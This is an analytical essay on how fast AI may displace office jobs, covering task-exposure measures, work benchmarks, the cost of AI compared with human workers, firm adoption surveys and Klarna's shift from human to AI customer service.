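A prediction can be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about when jobs will disappear and how many. Hinton was partly right about image reading and wrong about employment. Nine years after CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia, physicians still sign nearly all radiology reports. A similar lag in office work would put most of the job losses from today's AI in the mid-2030s, even if Amodei is right about the technology.

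People who expect rapid displacement can reasonably reply that the older tools were narrow. A radiology model that finds lung nodules cannot call the surgeon, write the full report or train the residents, so radiologists could do the work it left. A system that reads images, writes and holds a conversation might do that work too. Broady and colleagues argue that recent AI has eased the three bottlenecks on which the 2013 scores relied. Even some people who find the radiology example reassuring add a condition. The economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thinks most jobs are reasonably safe only as long as AI does not reach general intelligence, and Mousa writes that sharp gains in capability could change the outlook. Three famous predictions are also a small sample, and people tend to remember the ones that failed.

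The reply is convincing about capability but less so about timing, because better models do not by themselves change the payment rules, insurance contracts and licensing laws that did much to protect radiologists. Frey and Osborne have argued something similar in a reappraisal of their own paper. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, has advanced a great deal, but they still see bottlenecks that will prevent it from replacing people completely. They were writing about models of GPT-4's generation, however, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

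Most office workers lack a radiologist's legal protection, because the law does not require a licensed person to write marketing copy, answer a customer's complaint or fix a web page. Firms have already automated much of the work where no such rule applies and mistakes do little harm. Mousa reports that machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. Radiology is therefore a better guide to what will happen to auditors and lawyers than to copywriters or customer service staff.

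## Which office tasks AI can do, and why that is not a count of lost jobs

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading images is only one of their tasks, and a single score for the whole occupation, such as Frey and Osborne's, does not show this. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually rate each task separately and then add up the ratings for each occupation. Journalists and executives often quote this total, called the occupation's exposure, as if it were a number of lost jobs.

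### Rating tasks by the time AI could save

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It covers 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the database Frey and Osborne had used. People familiar with language models rated whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. They did this partly by rating the broader activities to which the tasks belong. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately.

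Each task got one of three labels. It was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time. It was exposed with software if that would take an extra program built around the model, for example one that searches a company's records. Otherwise it was not exposed. The main measure counts the middle group at half weight, because someone still has to pay for the software:

exposure = share directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with software

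The average occupation scores 14 percent on the human ratings if only directly exposed tasks count, 30 percent on the main measure, and 46 percent if the middle group counts in full. Fully counting tasks that need additional software, most of which did not exist in 2023, more than triples the score.

On its main measure, *GPTs are GPTs* made the widely cited estimate that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. A later version estimates that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs, and that the share rises to just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included.

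These figures are now dated. The raters assumed a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no information about recent events, so a list drawn up for the agents of late 2026 would probably be longer. The labels were also uncertain from the start. Most of the human raters did not work in the occupations they were judging, and they agreed with GPT-4 on which of the three labels to use only about 66 percent of the time. Barbers came out as fairly exposed because the method takes little account of how much each task matters to the job.

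Eloundou and colleagues said that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology, and that their measure does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that others who use the scores do not always repeat these limits.

### How exposure became 300 million jobs

In March 2023, the month Eloundou and colleagues released the first version of their paper, economists at Goldman Sachs published a similar study using their own ratings of O*NET activities. They estimated that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some degree and that AI could do up to a quarter of current work. When they extended the method to other countries, they estimated that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs were exposed to automation.

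The 300 million figure counts full-time equivalents, a qualification many headlines dropped. It adds up fractions of jobs, so a quarter of the work of each of four people counts as one full-time job. The worldwide total would be the same if 300 million people had all of their work exposed or if 1.2 billion had a quarter of it exposed. The second case is much closer to what the economists described. Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 estimate, expects AI to displace far fewer than a quarter of American workers.

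### Counting the tasks for which people use AI

Exposure on this definition describes what could happen. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to measure how much of it is happening. Both work at Anthropic, so they could compare the O*NET tasks with records of what people do with Claude.

Their measure, observed exposure, starts with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged feasible. It then drops any task for which work-related use of Claude was too rare in samples from August and November 2025. A task that people mostly hand over to Claude gets full weight, and one that Claude mostly assists with gets half weight. Each task also counts in proportion to the time it takes up in the occupation.

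AI could feasibly do 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but its observed use covers 33 percent. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) puts the figures for sales at 62 percent feasible and 27 percent observed. In architecture and engineering, 85 percent is feasible and about 4 percent is observed. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal limits, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the work as possible reasons for the gap. For example, "Authorize drug refills" counts as fully feasible, but they had not seen Claude do it.

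Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, score zero.

Korinek and colleagues average the scores and get 0.22 for office occupations, 0.01 for all others and 0.14 for the whole workforce. They consider these figures conservative because assisted use counts for only half, rarely seen tasks count as zero, and the data are from late 2025. The records also cover only Claude, although many people use ChatGPT or Copilot at work.

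A task counts toward the 0.14 score once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation still do it by hand, so the score does not mean that AI does 14 percent of American work. Meng and Chen (2026) stress in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the score measures coverage of tasks, not hours. Surveys they cite found that employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026.

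Some evidence suggests that observed exposure is the more useful of the two measures for thinking about jobs. For every 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of an occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such link. This evidence is weak, because Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight and it links observed exposure only to the Bureau's forecast.

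### One job under both measures

The table shows how the two scores are calculated for a hypothetical payroll clerk who works 40 hours a week on five tasks. It weights the tasks by time, as Massenkoff and McCrory do, whereas Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to the tasks that O*NET lists as core.

| Task | Hours | Could AI halve the time? | Hours counted as exposed | How people use AI for it | Hours counted as observed |
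|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering staff questions by email | 10 | Yes, a chatbot alone | 10 | AI answers by itself | 10 |
| Writing notices and reports | 6 | Yes, a chatbot alone | 6 | AI helps the clerk | 3 |
| Checking timesheets against contracts | 12 | Only with extra software | 6 | Not seen | 0 |
| Settling pay disputes in person | 8 | No | 0 | Not seen | 0 |
| Handling paper forms and cheques | 4 | No | 0 | Not seen | 0 |
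| Total | 40 | | 22 | | 13 |

The clerk's exposure is 22 hours out of 40, or 55 percent, and the observed exposure is 13 hours out of 40, or about 33 percent. Neither figure measures the clerk's chance of being dismissed, the share of payroll clerks who will be dismissed, or the time AI would save. If AI cut the time for the first three tasks in half, it would free 14 hours a week, or 35 percent of the job.

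That last figure may be too low. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their own labels, they found that a task usually passed the halving test when a model could do the core or nearly all of it. In that case, the saving on an exposed task would be well above half.

Weighting tasks by time makes a large difference for data entry keyers. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, one of a series on how people use Claude, found that only two of the keyers' nine listed tasks, or 22 percent, appeared in Claude conversations. But one of those two, reading source documents and typing in the data, is most of the job, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Massenkoff and McCrory put the keyers' observed exposure at 67 percent. Weighting has the opposite effect for microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

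The January report calculates a measure called effective AI coverage by multiplying each task's share of the working day by Claude's success rate on that task and adding up the results. Radiologists move up when occupations are ranked by this measure, because their two biggest tasks in O*NET are interpreting images and writing reports, and Claude's success rate on both is high. But Claude estimated the success rates from the conversations, and users choose what to bring to it, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether a hospital could hand over the reading of scans. The measure also leaves out the payment rules and liability that protect radiologists, which would matter even if a hospital could do so.

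### Tests on whole pieces of paid work

Exposure ratings are judgements about what a model could do. Since 2025, researchers have also given models complete pieces of work and checked the results.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals set tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet model, and produced their own versions. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders judged the best model's work as good as the human's, or better, in a little under half of the comparisons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) says this means AI could match or outperform up to 47 percent of professionals, but the figure is a share of comparisons, not of professionals. By December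 2025, OpenAI was reporting a share of about 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's version as finished work. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

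Both sets of results date from the same autumn, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between them. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the files it needs, and the model returns a document that a grader reads once. A freelance project may run for days and involve several kinds of file, and one broken file can make the whole delivery unusable. The Index also leans towards design and video, where the models of 2025 were weak, and leaves out much ordinary office work, so its 2.5 percent figure understates what AI can do in an accounts department. The figure is also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

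METR, whose estimate Amodei cites, instead measures the length of task that AI can finish. It gives models software tasks, records how long each one takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's January report gives METR's late-2025 figures as about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A year later, the strongest agents could often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

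A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours, and the tasks tested are mostly programming. This does not mean that the model can replace someone for five hours. A firm that needs a good result 95% of the time would have to give it much shorter tasks.

The January report makes a similar calculation from real use. When companies send tasks to Claude through their own software, with no conversation, the success rate falls from about 60 percent on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45 percent on those of five hours or more, reaching 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats the rate falls more slowly, and a straight line through the data reaches 50 percent at about 19 hours. This is probably in part because a person in a chat breaks the work into steps and corrects the model along the way. Users also avoid asking for things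 they expect to fail, which raises both figures.

Claude could handle tasks that would take a person two or more days when someone guided it, and tasks of about half a day when nobody did. This matters for displacement because a firm that wants Claude to handle the longer tasks has to keep someone to guide it.

### Why success on tasks does not add up to a job

Jobs contain many tasks that depend on one another, and AI does some of them better than others. Suppose a monthly report takes ten steps, and AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all ten steps will be right only 35 percent of the time, so the firm would get a wrong report about two months in three despite the high score on each step. Good agents now check and repair some of their own mistakes, so the share of correct reports can be much higher, depending on which mistakes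 the agent can detect.

Somebody then has to find the remaining errors. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do a task, *c* the time needed to check the AI's version, and *p* the chance that it is right. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p) × T

If AI gets a one-hour task right 70 percent of the time and checking its work takes 15 minutes, a person spends an average of 33 minutes on the task, including redoing the failures. If the check takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, and the firm would do better without AI. Even with a 95 percent success rate, the person would still spend 48 minutes when the check takes that long. The saving therefore depends heavily on how fast people can tell good work from bad. Checking whether a web page loads is much quicker than checking whether a contract leaves out a clause it should have had.

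Anthropic's staff have run into a limit on how much AI output they can review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. They now spend part of their time building tools to monitor the agents. Output per person has still risen in code written, sales closed and contracts processed, so the limit has slowed the gains but not cancelled them.

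Responsibility is a separate obstacle, because it can keep a person in the job even where AI makes fewer mistakes. A pharmacist is responsible for the refills they authorise, and an auditor for the accounts they sign. As with radiologists, better models alone do not change this. Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty with tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement, and with tasks such as negotiations that would require several people to change their habits at once.

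The tasks left to people also limit what automation can achieve. If AI did four-fifths of a job instantly and perfectly, the last fifth would still take a full day a week, so one worker could produce at most five times as much. The January report makes rough estimates for the whole economy. If Claude's users succeeded every time, the time they save would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. Allowing for failures cuts this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and also assuming that slow tasks hold up fast ones cuts it to between 0.6 and 0.8. These estimates assume that AI models and the way people use them stay as they were in late 2025 for ten years.

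AI can take over the skilled part of a job or the routine part. For technical writers, it can review published material and work out what needs revising, which leaves them drawing sketches and watching production. For property managers, it can do the routine record-keeping, which leaves them the negotiations. Two occupations with the same exposure can therefore become quite different jobs, and a score that only adds up tasks cannot show whether the remaining work will be more or less skilled.

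### Agents that take over the whole workflow

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, think all of this reasoning is out of date because it assumes that AI takes over tasks one at a time while a person coordinates the rest. They argue that an agent that receives a goal, chooses its own tools, checks its output and delivers a finished product also does the coordinating. In their bookkeeping example, if agents can close the monthly accounts at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer can catch the remaining errors of fifty agents, a firm has no reason to keep fifty bookkeepers for the last fifth of the work. It would keep a small team to handle the exceptions.

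A firm can eliminate partly automated jobs by pooling their remaining tasks and giving them to a few people. This is the best answer to the argument that jobs will survive because AI leaves some of their tasks undone. Software development supports it, since AI agents can often finish a day's programming without handing it back to a person.

The numbers that Gupta and Kumar attach to the argument are much weaker. They multiply estimates of AI's ability, how much of a workflow an agent can cover, and how fast firms will adopt it, and project that 93 percent of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will reach at least moderate risk by 2030. These scores are modelled, not observed. The occupations they single out, with scores between 0.43 and 0.47, include judges, which is hard to take seriously when the law requires a human judge. Judges and credit analysts still fall well short of the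 0.65 that they count as high risk. Their method lowers a task's score when its description contains words such as "negotiate" or "certify", but they admit that it misses tasks that need a person and are described without those words.

The bookkeeping example also depends on fast checking. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and checks fifty agents has 48 minutes a week for each. That may be enough when errors show up on their own, as when a program fails its tests or the accounts do not balance. But a payment posted to the wrong customer leaves the accounts balanced, and finding it can take as long as redoing the work.

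## What AI work costs compared with a worker, and how fast firms adopt it

A firm will hand its bookkeeping to AI agents only if the agents, the person who checks them and the work of connecting them to the firm's records cost less than the bookkeepers. It is hard to tell from the headlines whether they do. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply since 2022, yet in 2026 some large companies overspent on AI and began to ration it. Both can happen because firms buy more AI, and better AI, as it gets cheaper.

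### Falling prices for the same ability

AI providers usually quote a price per million tokens. A fair comparison over time has to look at models of similar ability, since a 2026 model does better work per token than one from 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of matching well-known models' scores on six tests fell. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 percent at $0.18, about a two-hundredth of the price. Depending on the test and the score, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Epoch AI was unsure that the steepest falls would last, because they all came in the final year of its data, which end in early 2025.

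The price per token doesn't show how many tokens a model needs. "Reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole test. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching the same score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate varied widely. On a set of hard science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate for software engineering, where agents are most useful, is the least certain because it rests on 21 price points.

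Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms. Better chips explain some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. Together, better algorithms and chips would cut prices about 4.5-fold a year, close to the low end of the measured range. Competition between providers probably also lowered prices, but it is the least dependable of the three causes because a provider with few rivals could charge close to the wage of the worker its AI replaces.

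AI models kept getting cheaper in autumn 2026. According to *AI agents*, eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September and said that it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5.

### Why AI bills rose anyway

Many buyers move to the newest models rather than staying at a fixed level of ability, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. About half of the models' progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per test run.

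Agents push bills up further. A chatbot answers once, while an agent may take hundreds of steps and reread its growing record of the job at each one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes research in which the same agent could cost up to 30 times as much on one run of a task as on another. Agents also could not predict their own token use, so a firm learns the price of a job only when it is finished. The differences average out over thousands of jobs, but a manager setting a budget in advance has little basis for an estimate.

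Some firms underestimated how much they would spend on AI. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber's engineers used up the company's entire 2026 AI budget within months. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, and one of its executives said that the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta dropped internal leaderboards that ranked employees by token use. Some of the spending was wasteful. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio from the consultancy Accenture in which staff turning PDFs into presentation slides were named as a big source of token use.

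A few teams spend more on computing than on people. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that his team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". But his team does deep-learning research, which needs a great deal of computing whether or not AI does any of the staff's work. Such spending is rare even among software companies. Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, estimates that the top 1 percent of them spend $89,000 per engineer a year on AI, about 40 percent of the full cost of a senior engineer, while the median company spends $137.

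Whether AI costs more than a worker depends on how much work it adds as well as the size of the bill. A firm that spends $7,500 a month on agents for an engineer gets a bargain if the engineer then does the work of three people, but probably loses money if the engineer does the work of one and a quarter. AI is no longer a trivial expense for heavy users, who now have a reason to ask which tasks are worth the money.

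Buyers may also have been paying less than the service costs to provide. Landymore argues that providers have in effect subsidised tokens to win customers. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, notes that Anthropic put metered caps on agent use from 14 June 2026, replacing plans that had allowed heavy use for a flat fee. Higher charges would hurt the heaviest users first. But if the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, a doubling of prices would set buyers back by only about five months. Epoch AI similarly notes that firms pay running costs on every use, but that these costs fall quickly for any fixed level of ability.

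### When AI is cheaper than the worker

Whether AI is worth using for a task depends on the whole cost of a finished piece of work. Suppose that a firm runs the AI, has a person check the result, and runs it again if the result is wrong. AI is cheaper than the worker when

(c + r)/p + F/N < W

- *c* is the cost of one AI attempt, mainly tokens.
- *r* is the cost of checking one attempt.
- *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the firm needs 1/*p* attempts on average.
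- *F* is the set-up cost, such as connecting the AI to the firm's records, and *N* is the number of tasks over which the firm spreads it.
- *W* is what the worker costs for the same task, including benefits and payroll tax.

The table shows invented numbers for a task that costs $15 in wages, perhaps 15 minutes of an accountant's time. Every row includes a set-up cost of $2.50 per task.

| Case | AI cost per attempt | Checking cost per attempt | Success rate | Total cost per finished task | Cheaper |
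|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | $5.00 | 70% | $12.50 | AI |
| AI fails more often | $2.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $16.50 | Worker |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $0.20 | $5.00 | 70% | $9.93 | AI |
| Cheaper tokens, more failures | $0.20 | $5.00 | 50% | $12.90 | AI |
| Cheaper tokens, checking takes half as long | $0.20 | $2.50 | 70% | $6.36 | AI |

Under the starting assumptions, AI saves the firm $2.50 a task. If the success rate drops to 50 percent, the firm pays for an average of two attempts and two checks per task, which costs more than using a worker. The two cost the same when AI succeeds 56 percent of the time.

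A tenfold cut in token costs, which would take about a year at recent rates, would make AI cheaper than a worker even at a 50 percent success rate. Another tenfold cut would save only about 26 cents a task, while halving the time spent on checking would save $3.57. Even if the AI were free, it would need to succeed 40 percent of the time to cover the cost of checking its work. Cheaper tokens will therefore make AI worth using for more of the tasks that are quick to check, but will make much less difference for contracts or audits, which take longer to check.

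The same arithmetic can justify the newest and most expensive model when the work is expensive to check. If that model costs $6 an attempt and succeeds 95 percent of the time, it raises the cost of the $15 task from $12.50 to $14.08. But on a task that costs $20 to check, it cuts the total from $33.93 to $29.87, because each failure it avoids saves a $20 check.

The rule favors AI because it assumes that the checker catches every error and that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. An AI that misreads a contract once will often misread it again, and a person then has to do the task. If people redo all the failures, the cost at the starting point rises from $12.50 to $14.00, and the remaining saving might be too small to persuade a manager to use AI.

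The set-up cost explains much of the difference between large and small firms. A $25,000 set-up cost comes to $2.50 a task for a firm with 10,000 tasks, but $25 a task for a firm with 1,000, which is more than the worker costs even before the expense of running the AI. Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and many less valuable tasks to be automated much later or never.

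A 2024 study by Thompson's group at MIT found that most of the work exposed to computer vision, AI that interprets images, was not yet worth automating. Thompson told Goldman Sachs that a task may need such an exacting system that it would be expensive to run. The study is now dated. A vision system of that kind typically had to be trained for one narrow job, so a firm faced a large set-up cost. Today the firm can rent a general model that already reads text and images, pay for each use, and expect the same ability to get cheaper every year.

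Some of the old costs remain. An AI that gives medical advice needs access to private records, and somebody has to arrange this lawfully and safely. Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models, something like a Microsoft Office for AI. Without them, each firm has to build its own tools and pay the full set-up cost. He considers programming an exception, because the models are already good at it and programmers know how to instruct them and find their mistakes. This helps explain why the biggest AI bills are in software.

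### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption range from under 20% to nearly 90%, mainly because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights the answers by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 staff counts 1,000 times as much as a firm with one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and one of executives. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives more recent Census results.

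Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts the businesses in its records that paid for an AI product. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people around the world about their organisations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents the two results side by side. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

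| Who or what the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 21 Sept–4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
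| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Survey respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

Firm size accounts for most of the differences between adoption estimates. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56 percent of workers despite making up less than 1 percent of firms. A count of firms therefore mostly reflects small businesses such as restaurants, builders and shops. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, 36 percent of respondents work for organisations with more than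 $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but its sample includes only one card company's customers, which is too narrow to support that claim.

The Census series is the best guide to change over time, though the Bureau has altered the question twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms saying they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau began to ask about use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. A chart that spans this change therefore shows a jump in adoption that did not happen. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to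 24.6 percent eleven months later.

Since 19 October 2026, the Census Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order by President Trump renamed AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which explains that the term used to be AI. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that more firms have since answered that they do not know. Results from late October onwards may therefore be of little use for judging whether adoption is still rising.

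Among firms using AI in the Census supplement, 57 percent used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to do any task outright. Firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on reorganising around it were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment, but only about 2 percent of firms reported any reduction. The number of functions a firm has changed with AI is therefore probably a better predictor of displacement than whether it uses AI at all.

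### How much of the working day involves AI

Hours of AI use are more relevant to jobs than the number of firms using it. In surveys cited by Meng and Chen, American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 1.6 to 2.5 hours of use and 34 to 53 minutes saved.

These averages include people who never use AI. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used it for work, and 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Executives do not use AI much more than their staff do. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

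An hour spent with AI saved about 21 minutes. It would have saved a full hour if AI had halved the time those tasks took, which is the test behind the exposure ratings. So people are either using AI on tasks where it helps less than the ratings imply, or losing time instructing and correcting it. Workers may also misjudge their savings, since few time the same task with and without AI.

If all 163.6 million employed Americans had saved time at these rates, and employers had converted every saved hour into job cuts, there would be between 2.3 and 3.6 million fewer jobs. This is the upper limit on the job losses that the time savings reported so far could have caused. Actual losses would be far smaller if workers spent the saved time on other work or longer breaks.

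The surveys measure how workers spend their own time, so they miss agents that answer customers or write code unsupervised, a use of AI that could displace many people. At Anthropic, agents already work several hours for every hour an employee works. Few firms resemble Anthropic, but as others hand whole tasks to agents, AI could do a growing share of the work while the time people spend using it barely changes.

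### Slow diffusion in the past and the case for faster diffusion now

Suppose the share of hours spent with AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over the eighteen months to mid-2026. If it keeps gaining the same number of points each year, it will reach about 13 percent by the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by about a third each year, it will reach about 23 percent. Neither path would bring AI into most office work by 2030, so mass displacement by then would require much faster adoption, or unattended agents doing much of the work.

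History suggests that AI adoption will not speed up by much. Thompson points to the automation of routine tasks that began in the 1980s. Decades later, computers do only a fraction of the routine tasks people could imagine them doing. He expects adoption of AI to take much longer than the growth of its capabilities. Firms' recent expectations have also been modest. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports that just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected much faster growth than they achieved.

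AI may spread faster than electricity did because firms have to buy less to start using it. Factories had to replace their machines to electrify, whereas offices already have the internet connection they need for AI. Workers can also start without waiting for their employer, and the Census working paper found firms where staff used AI for their tasks although the firm had not formally adopted it. AI may also lower its own set-up cost. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents.

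Recent Census data give this case some support. Willison calculates that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the survey period ending in early October 2026, up from about 30 percent in February. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey seemed to show large firms losing interest. Health care is the standard example of an industry slow to computerise, but 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses now use AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms.

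Agents are spreading less evenly than chatbots. Forty percent of McKinsey's respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. If that gap persists, displacement by 2030 would come mainly from large employers. That could still affect many people, because firms with at least 250 staff employ more than half of American workers.

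## What happened at firms that replaced workers with AI

Of the large employers that say AI has taken over particular jobs, five have disclosed enough about staff numbers and results for outsiders to see what happened: the Swedish payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and the American technology companies Salesforce, IBM and Block. They are not a representative sample, because most firms that reduce staff by using AI never describe it, and several of these five were selling AI or trying to impress investors.

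### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced that a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models had been answering its customers for a month. According to the announcement, carried in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

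Klarna's figure of 700 agents is an estimate of workload, not a count of people dismissed. It implies that one human agent would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or one every three minutes of working time. If a chat with a person took 11 minutes, each agent would have had to handle about four at once. Had Klarna assumed two at once, the estimate would have been about 1,300 agents. Outsourcing companies employed most of Klarna's human agents, so most jobs lost to the assistant would not appear in Klarna's own headcount.

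Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,000 three years later. CX Dive (2025) reports that the company laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024 as it prepared to list on the stock market. Companies preparing to list have reasons to cut costs even if they don't use a chatbot.

In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the quality of its support had suffered. The company began recruiting people for customer service again, and GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) describes this as a return to human support, though it was partial at most. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes human help as a "VIP treatment" tier, with an "Uber-like" staffing test that lets Klarna add people when demand rises. The AI assistant also took on more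 work, and on a November 2025 earnings call Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna plans to make its next reduction without layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 because about 20 percent of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, the workforce would fall below 2,000 within two years. To reach that level by 2030, Klarna would need to leave only about half of the vacancies unfilled, but there would still be about 1,000 fewer jobs for applicants.

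Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.009 billion, up 12 percent in a year, and a net loss of $65 million, $30 million less than a year earlier. The smaller loss may not be due to AI, because the amount Klarna set aside for bad loans also fell, from 0.72 to 0.56 percent of the value of purchases. On $36.1 billion of purchases, that difference is worth about $58 million, more than the $35 million improvement in adjusted operating profit.

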